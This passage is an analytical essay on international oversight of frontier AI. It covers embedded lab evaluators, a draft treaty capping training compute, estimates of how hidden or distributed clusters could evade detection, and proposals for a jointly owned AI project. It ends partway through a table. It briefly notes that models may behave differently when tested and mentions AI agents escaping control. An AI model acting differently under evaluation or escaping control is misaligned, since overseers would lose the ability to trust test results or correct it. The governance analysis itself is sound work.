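A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily inspectors could lose this source of information. Before the company announced its evaluators, it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, an inspectorate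 that relies on staff needs rules that set out what they may disclose and protect them when they disclose it.

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR used internal data and staff interviews, in a project that began before the embedded programme. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also admitted that the company had redacted a lot, which made the report harder for others to check.

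### Do the premises of 1946 apply to AI?

Barnard and colleagues started from the overlap between peaceful and military atomic work, which is even greater in AI. Nuclear inspectors at least know which materials to look for. A model that can find software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for an attacker, and it may have learned to do both in the same training run. AI inspectors therefore have to judge the finished model and how people use it.

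Evaluators do not yet know how to test well whether an AI model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the tested settings. A model may behave differently in a test, whereas uranium's enrichment does not change when someone measures it. Even a perfect record of how a developer trained a model would not solve this problem.

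The consultants also feared that inspectors would know less than operators. This concern applies well to AI, since much of the latest research happens inside a few companies that do not publish all of it. Embedding evaluators in the companies is a sensible response, and it resembles the consultants' idea that people learn a technology best by working with it. However, the evaluators observe the work but do not run it, and Anthropic's do not see the model's architecture.

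The independent researchers are also few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory, and compared them unfavourably with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks. Nobody knows the right number for an AI company, but six people who must read internal documents, interview staff and design their own tests will have to leave much unexamined.

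The fear that policing would attract poor recruits looks weaker, because METR's findings suggest that capable people will do this work. Money may be a bigger difficulty, because the evaluators are mostly small non-profits and the companies choose who examines them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluators.

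Protecting secrets is probably a bigger problem than it was in 1946, because an AI inspector might be able to copy a model's weights, while a nuclear inspector cannot carry away a reactor. Even without the weights, an inspector might learn a training method that would be very valuable to a competitor. The information outsiders most need to judge a risk can also be the information a company most wants to protect. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that explaining the acceleration would help others go faster.

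Baker and colleagues' trusted clusters could ease this problem for tests that give a simple result, but they would help much less with open-ended investigations, in which inspectors have to read documents and follow up on what they find.

Finally, the consultants worried that research would overtake the rules. Still, AI is in some ways easier to inspect than centrifuge enrichment. Frontier training takes place in large data centres that use a lot of power. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could begin at a handful of factories, whereas uranium mining has no such convenient starting point.

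But data centres may shrink, as enrichment plants did. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a project that needed 100,000 chips will need 10,000 and about 14 megawatts. A second discovery of that size would reduce that to 1,000 chips, below the scale that Baker and colleagues' scheme covers. Such a discovery might be a few pages of mathematics and code, and the experiments that led to it might use too little computing power for inspectors to notice.

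Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably cannot permanently stop any particular AI capability from spreading. They see inspection as a way to monitor frontier AI, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities are widely available. This aim is more modest than that of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which was meant to keep bomb-making out of national hands permanently.

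The arrangements of 2026 also leave out rivalry between governments, on which most of the 1946 argument rested. The American evaluators examine companies that invited them, and the Commission regulates companies that want to sell in Europe. Neither arrangement lets the United States and China inspect each other's government data centres. The companies compete with one another, however, and their arguments over trade secrets give some idea of how difficult inspection between hostile governments would be.

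## A treaty limit on training runs, policed by inspection

A treaty could give AI inspectors a clear limit to enforce without putting AI under international ownership. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that research could take decades.

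Their main fear is misalignment, and they reject a joint international AI project because they think nobody yet knows how to align the AI it would build. Under their agreement, companies and governments would keep their chips, and inspectors would make sure nobody used them to train more powerful models. The authors admit that the political will for this does not exist.

### The council and the limits

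An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a director-general would run the monitoring, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

The technical body would apply these rules to training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may carry it out without reporting it. |
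| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the code, data and planned size in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Members must prevent it, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Members must prevent it. |

The fourth rule deals with models that already exist. Many developers have published their models' weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop anyone from improving them much.

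The main limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models with public weights, would have broken it. Training them took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose to limit the computing used in training as the best available substitute, and set the limit below the level at which they expected danger.

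Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it at a monitored site. Members would have 120 days to register these clusters. A large data centre could stay where it was, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

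### A mine and a training run

The draft closely follows the logic of 1946. If anyone breaks the training limits without permission, members are to assume that the purpose is superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove a motive. But an illegal training run is much harder to see than an illegal uranium mine. A mine needs roads, digging and a place for waste, while a training run can start on chips that were lawfully running an old model the day before, without any change outside the building.

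An undeclared data centre is a better equivalent of the mine, because it breaks the agreement whatever its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The signal is also weaker for small clusters because more people have innocent reasons to own them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department might own twenty and fail to register them. That would break the rule, but it would be very weak evidence that the department was building a superintelligence. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be much stronger evidence.

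Exceptions make the line even less clear. If the technical body lets a company exceed 10²⁴ FLOP for a medical model, inspectors must check that the company is not training a general model instead, which is the old problem of diversion. The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Those are probably the sites a rival government would most want to see.

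### Twenty-nine days

Suppose a hidden cluster has 1,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and the owner manages to use 40 per cent of that capacity.

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Scher and colleagues estimate 11.7 days for 1,000 H100s because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast. On either estimate, a cluster this size could exceed the main limit within a month, and they are unsure it would be found. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as assumed earlier, it would need 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price.

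Smuggling makes this a practical worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 such clusters, though nobody knows how many of these chips are in one place.

The 16-chip rule is meant to keep unmonitored clusters too slow to matter. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years by the paper's figures. However, finding all the small clusters would take time. Under the paper's timetable, inspectors would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips from the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to reach the rest.

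### How the line moves

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. That is more computing than was used to train either of the two 2025 models that the limit would have excluded.

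The true rate is very uncertain. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year in *The Closing Window* (2026). The table shows what different rates would mean after two years, with tenfold added as an illustration. The last column shows how long 16 chips would take to match what took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

| Yearly gain | Gain after two years | Limit needed to keep capability the same | Time for 16 chips |
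|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | About 200 days |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10²² FLOP | About 18 days |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 12 hours |

These figures assume steady progress that helps small training runs as much as large ones. Real progress is less regular. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors might get little warning of another such discovery.

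Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, only four of which set a ceiling on training: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest equals about six years of progress at the threefold rate, but less than two at the sixtyfold rate. A low ceiling therefore gives more time, but nobody can say how much.

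The two proposals with the highest ceilings also limit a cluster's speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP a second, or 10,000 and 100,000 chips like those in the example. A limit on speed is a clearer rule than a limit on a training run, because inspectors can count chips more easily than operations. But it would not stop someone from training for longer on a smaller cluster.

### Changing the limit

The agreement would let its members change its limits. In an emergency, the director-general could lower the training limits or the 16-chip threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The technical body would also test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether the same amount of computing was producing more capable systems.

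Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It would also let either country block a cut. If China suspected that the United States wanted a lower limit mainly to hold back Chinese companies, it could block the change by waiting thirty days.

Lower limits also make inspection harder. At the threefold rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips for 29 days would need only 111 chips for the same time two years later, and eventually ordinary computers could do it. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

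They therefore want to slow the progress itself. Members would ban or control research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps people train them outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Over the decades the authors have in mind, these research limits would matter more than the starting number. If the limits cut the yearly gain to 20 per cent, the same computing would do about six times as much after ten years, and the council could probably adjust. At the threefold rate, it would do about 59,000 times as much.

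### Research that nobody sees

A research ban has no equivalent of the mine, because a few people working on a new idea may leave inspectors nothing to see.

Scher and colleagues reply that few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the critical group is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and place auditors in organisations that do similar work. They could also offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors might notice a secret discovery when someone used it, because training runs above 10²² FLOP would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list.

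This is a reasonable answer for a large secret programme, which would have to recruit experts whose absence others might notice. It is much weaker for a small one, and the paper acknowledges that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI could escape attention. Barnett adds that states may refuse to open classified research programmes, and that watching researchers would achieve far less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

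Tracking scientists could also help an authoritarian government. The authors acknowledge this danger but think it is smaller than the danger of letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is without a treaty.

### Training spread across many sites

A developer could also divide one training run among many small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres. If this made training 30 per cent more expensive, a government that wanted to cheat could easily afford it.

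The method already works on a small scale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. If the technique keeps improving, within a decade inspectors could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically.

The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, wherever they are, so a split run would still be illegal, though it might go undetected. With the same 30 per cent penalty, 82 separate groups of 16 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, for about $41 million in 2025 prices. The real penalty for such small groups would probably be higher, because they would have to exchange results over slower connections.

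The authors' main defence is to ban research into such training before it improves. They also suggest that the technical body could reduce the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster to eight chips. Barnett proposes limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies. He admits that a capable government might disguise the traffic. These measures would probably work better against companies than against states.

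### Giving up better AI

The agreement would have major drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead.

They reply that people could keep using existing models and building specialised ones, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the limit. Much therefore depends on the size of the risk, and someone who put it at one in 100,000 could reasonably refuse to give up decades of medical and economic progress. The authors cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is enough to take the risk seriously, but most respondents gave a lower figure.

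Others would accept a short pause but not a long one, because they expect AI systems to do much of the research on alignment. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. They accept that this approach could work, but argue that nobody should rely on it alone.

The promise that people could keep their existing models also depends on when governments act. In August 2025, the authors thought those models were not obviously able to speed up work on superintelligence by much. Governments that signed later would have to judge more capable models. Barnett warns that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which is much harder, and no government could prove it had deleted every copy.

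### Acting on a violation

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, but the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Baruch had wanted to remove this kind of veto from the punishment of atomic violations, whereas this agreement would give it to the two countries with the most advanced AI.

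The agreement partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns. The governments would also use their own intelligence agencies. Any member with credible evidence could act alone. It would normally begin with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

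The threat of a strike might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that China or the United States would calmly accept a strike by the other. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Since then, inspectors have been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. A government that broke this promise and expelled the inspectors could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours with 100,000 of the chips in the example, although training a much larger model would take longer. Destroying the world's AI chips would give other countries far more time, perhaps a decade or more, but the agreement would not require this, so that people could go on using today's AI.

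### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The two governments have agreed to much less, namely a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits on 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, with the next exchange expected in November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

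Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). One of them, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said each government would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has suggested further topics, including AI agents that escape control and the spread of biological and cyber weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In November he said he also expected the US and China to share good practice in testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A limit on training is not among these topics.

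Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump said in a speech at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation or anything else that could restrain the technology. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December.

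Scher and colleagues imagined governments reaching their treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels. The incident channel fits that early stage. Later, each country would notify the other before large training runs, and they would negotiate limits only after that.

Chips are a more immediate obstacle. Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as the technical body tracked them. This access would be one of China's main reasons to join, but American policy is moving the other way. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the treaty would require the United States to give it up.

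## Proposals for an internationally owned AI project

Scher and colleagues propose stopping everyone from building more powerful AI. Other writers propose letting one international project build it and share the results. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, though people have also used the name for a safety-testing institute and for a European rival to OpenAI. A jointly owned laboratory would meet the conditions of the 1946 argument only if it also had an international monopoly.

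Four proposals are detailed enough to compare. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), described an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that set up a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed a mainly European laboratory in *Building CERN for AI* in early 2025. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI but too few resources to keep up with the United States and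 China on their own.

| Design | What the project would own | Members | Are rivals illegal? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One secure laboratory and its models | Any state that signs the treaty | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Left open |
| MacAskill | The models and other intellectual property | The United States, eight allies and later investors | In member states, above 10²⁷ FLOP, unless the project approves | Members, with votes weighted by investment |
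| Centre for Future Generations | A central research hub and its models | EU countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | No | A board of national political representatives |
| Abecassis and colleagues | A few core facilities and jointly developed models | Bridge powers | No | Left to the founders |

The designs also differ in who would operate the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would bring scientists into the consortium's own laboratory, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have run its own plants. MacAskill's project would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build them.

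### Who else could train a model

Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to the monopoly proposed in 1946. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the idea, alongside a global cap on the computing used in a training run. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any run above the limit, and would check that other members did the same. The suggested limit was already low in 2023. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that training GPT-4, released that March, took about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit.

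The consortium would start with models of about GPT-4's ability and try to build safer designs. It would move on to more capable models only after showing that the first were safe. It would also share scientific results, such as new medicines, with all its members. Like the Authority's supply of fuel and power, this sharing would weaken a country's excuse for breaking the ban.

However, Hausenloy and colleagues leave the hardest questions to others, including whether governments would accept the ban and how members would vote. They expect cloud companies' existing records to be enough for domestic enforcement, but those records would not help against a government that trained models in its own data centres. Against a country that refused to sign, they would rely mainly on cutting off its supply of AI chips.

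MacAskill's monopoly is weaker because, although he wants members to ban all frontier training outside the project, his draft treaty would let a member exceed 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved the run. Inspectors would have to check that the new model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This is licensing, so approved runs would need the kind of inspection the consultants had hoped to reduce. Members could also do a lot of training without approval, since 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples would need about 290 days to reach the limit.

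The treaty would not bind countries outside the project. Those that stayed below the limit and did not attack members would get access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The threat of losing that trade could persuade a small country, but China would have less to lose because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips.

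MacAskill proposes inviting China to join as a non-founding member. Even if China bought all the equity on sale to non-founders, it would have 23 per cent, too little to block any decision. Gromyko rejected foreign control of Soviet atomic plants in 1946, and a Chinese government seems unlikely to accept foreign control of its most advanced AI on these terms. Without China, the project would at best be a monopoly shared by allies.

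The other two designs do not try to create a monopoly. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to catch up economically, reduce its dependence on foreign technology and develop trustworthy AI. Abecassis and colleagues also want independence, and think a capable joint project would strengthen its members' position in negotiations over AI rules. These aims are sensible, but a jointly owned laboratory without a ban would add a competitor to the race, even if it replaced some of its members' national projects.

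### MacAskill's voting rules in full

MacAskill's plan would allocate votes by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

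Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. So to carry a major decision, the United States would need:

66.7 − 52 = 14.7 more percentage points

6 − 1 = 5 more founders

The table assumes that all the equity carries votes and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares of about 1.9 per cent each.

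| In favour | Share of votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| The United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails by 5.3 points |
| The United States and all eight other founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The United States and all the non-founders | 85% | 1 | Passes | Fails for lack of founders |

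The United States could therefore win every ordinary vote alone and block every major one. Its allies would have influence over major decisions, because any four founders could block one by refusing consent. Without votes from outside the founding group, the United States would need all eight allies to pass a major decision, since seven would bring it to only 65.1 per cent.

MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then get the 14.7 more points it needs from any combination of members, and could pass a major decision that all eight allies opposed.

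Companies could also buy equity, but without voting rights, and MacAskill does not explain how this would affect the count. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only equity that carried votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough under the draft treaty to make every decision alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent, if the project counted only issued equity. Negotiators could easily settle these details, but the details show how much depends on the founders' test.

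The list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it learns, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Pausing a training run is not on the list, so the United States might decide that alone, unless the project's safety policy, which would need a two-thirds vote, specified when to pause.

Enforcement also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block action against itself. Baruch had insisted that no great power should be able to do this. MacAskill openly accepts this veto to make the project feasible, because he thinks the United States would probably dominate AI anyway and would not join a project on equal terms.

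### What Intelsat's history shows

MacAskill based much of this proposal on Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States passed a law in August 1962 that committed it to a global satellite system, and signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

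The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from its partners. After 60 days of disagreement about matters such as budgets, contracts or launches, it needed only 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

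The arrangement lasted less than nine years. The Americans had promised to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect in 1973. Those terms capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979.

This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of an important technology, and even give up its majority. But sharing control was easier for the United States because it mainly wanted to influence the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to do the same.

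Intelsat is weaker evidence for a lasting monopoly. It had very little competition for more than a decade, partly because the interim agreements ruled out separate regional systems, but probably more because the Europeans lacked the technology. They considered threatening to build their own system but realised they could not. The Soviet Union was outside Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small.

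Intelsat's members built domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Intelsat lost much of its telephone business to undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. If training a given AI model keeps getting cheaper, an internationally owned AI project could lose its monopoly in much the same way, and probably faster.

Armed forces also kept their own classified satellites outside Intelsat. If governments demanded a similar exemption for military AI, the project would lose control over military uses, as Euratom did, and those are the uses for which control matters most under the 1946 argument.

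### What the projects could afford

The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its laboratory would need €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Plans for 2026 were more than twice as large, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The European project would need less than €12 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the 2026 figure.

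The comparison makes the European project look smaller than it is, because much of the companies' spending is on running models and other cloud services for customers. Training costs are a better guide. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. On those figures, €25 billion would pay for one leading cluster. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that the projections are unreliable, and cite other forecasts that a 2028 cluster will cost hundreds of billions.

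Supporters of a partnership reply that it need not match American spending, since the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got fairly close to the frontier for much less. A model that close to the frontier would be useful to the partnership's members, but much less useful to an international monopoly, which would have to stay ahead of everyone else.

MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it would have enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. He expects the largest run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much and members paid in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the eight other founders would together pay $150 billion. If those eight split their share equally, each would pay almost $19 billion,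 which Germany could afford far more easily than New Zealand.

Money would not make the bridge powers independent either, because they would still buy most of their chips from American companies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic security reasons, and cut off its allies almost by accident. Leicht thinks that middle powers are poorly equipped to compete at the frontier, but that such episodes may convince them they have to. Export controls could also stop chips from reaching the bridge powers' laboratory, which would leave them as dependent on Washington as Eurodif's shareholders were on Paris.

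### Could a joint project move fast enough?

Intelsat took two years to set up and another five to cover the world, which would be very slow for AI. The Centre for Future Generations rejected a new treaty organisation like the original CERN because it would also be too slow. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, an existing type of EU partnership between governments and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, started work ten months after officials proposed it.

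EuroHPC also shows that recruiting staff can be harder than starting work. By the end of 2023 it had just 36 staff and was struggling to recruit specialists. A frontier laboratory would need many more people and would have to compete with companies that pay researchers millions. Abecassis and colleagues argue that good salaries and a responsible mission could attract them. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is rather generous, because it includes people who left for American companies long ago. Abecassis and colleagues themselves think Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite ample money and chips.

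MacAskill proposes hiring companies that already employ the people needed, and starting with a small group of allies under an interim treaty. This would certainly be quicker than building a laboratory from nothing. But it would make the project dependent on its contractors, because the companies would know far more about the AI than the governments that owned it. The consultants of 1946 wanted the Authority to run its own plants partly to avoid this problem.

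### The case for an inspectorate first

Many advocates of AI regulation think a joint project is a distraction. They want governments to agree on red lines, meaning things that no AI developer may do, and create an inspectorate to enforce them. They argue that the version of a "CERN for AI" that governments might fund is another laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. A version that stopped the race, they say, would require the leading companies to close or merge their projects, and persuading them would be much harder than setting up an inspectorate. They also think governments lack the will to enforce rules more than they lack research.

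Inspection currently has more political support. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that on 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement has no legal force, and the United States and China did not sign it. Some governments are also interested in building AI together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

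Supporters of a joint project reply that inspection leaves the competitors in place. Each company or government would still want to get as close to the red line as it could, and would have a motive to accuse its rivals of crossing it. Hausenloy and colleagues add that testing a finished model may be too late, because dangerous abilities can appear during training. This is a good objection to testing alone, but a much weaker one to the kind of treaty Scher and colleagues proposed, under which inspectors approve training runs in advance.

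The supporters of inspection have the better argument about which should come first. Any project with a monopoly needs inspectors to find illegal training runs, but inspection can work without a project. Governments could start with inspection and add a joint project later if a ban proved hard to sustain because countries badly wanted the benefits they were missing.

### One project with all the power

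A successful monopoly could also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the project with the only AGI might be able to dominate everyone else, including the project's own members. MacAskill lists this among his main worries, along with bureaucracy and bad decisions. With several competing developers, no single group would have that much power, but the race between them might lead to disaster.

MacAskill replies that the likely alternative may be a project controlled by the United States alone, and that a coalition of democracies would restrain its strongest member better than that member would restrain itself. The founders could forbid the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. He also proposes physical safeguards, such as kill switches and model weights split among the founders.

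The coalition would be better than unchecked American control, but the outside checks would apply mainly to major decisions, and the United States could decide everything else. The nine founders would also make choices for the whole world. MacAskill admits this is unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. A project run by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but he thinks it would be less feasible and could get stuck in the Security Council.

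### Shares in private companies

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to spread ownership. Companies would keep developing AGI under government regulation, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this would be relatively easy to set up because it builds on existing company law, and that it would include more of the world than a project run by one government.

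Under this model, no international body would own the AI, and foreign shareholders would depend on the laws of the company's home country. Owning shares may not give them access to what the company produces. Iran's share in Eurodif, for example, brought it dividends but no uranium. A foreign investor in an American AI company might likewise receive profits but have no say over whether its own country could use the AI.

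MacAskill's comparison of a joint project with regulated private companies suggests that the project's supporters would respond that open investment does not create a monopoly, so companies would keep racing, and that governments would probably protect model weights better. MacAskill concedes that private development would be less centralised and might produce more innovation.

The response about racing is strong, but open investment could be combined with inspection. A limit on training runs would work the same way whoever held the shares, and wide ownership might make the limit easier to accept, because more countries would profit from the AI that companies could still legally build.

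## What a host state could take from an international AI cluster

Like the atomic plants proposed in 1946, an internationally owned AI project could be seized by its host, because its data centres would stand on that country's soil and depend on its police and power grid. The host could also take things that no atomic plant contained, some of them without anyone noticing.

| What the host takes | How soon it is useful | Do the other members lose it? | Can the host copy it unseen? |
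|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their power supply | At once, if the host can keep the cluster running | Yes | No |
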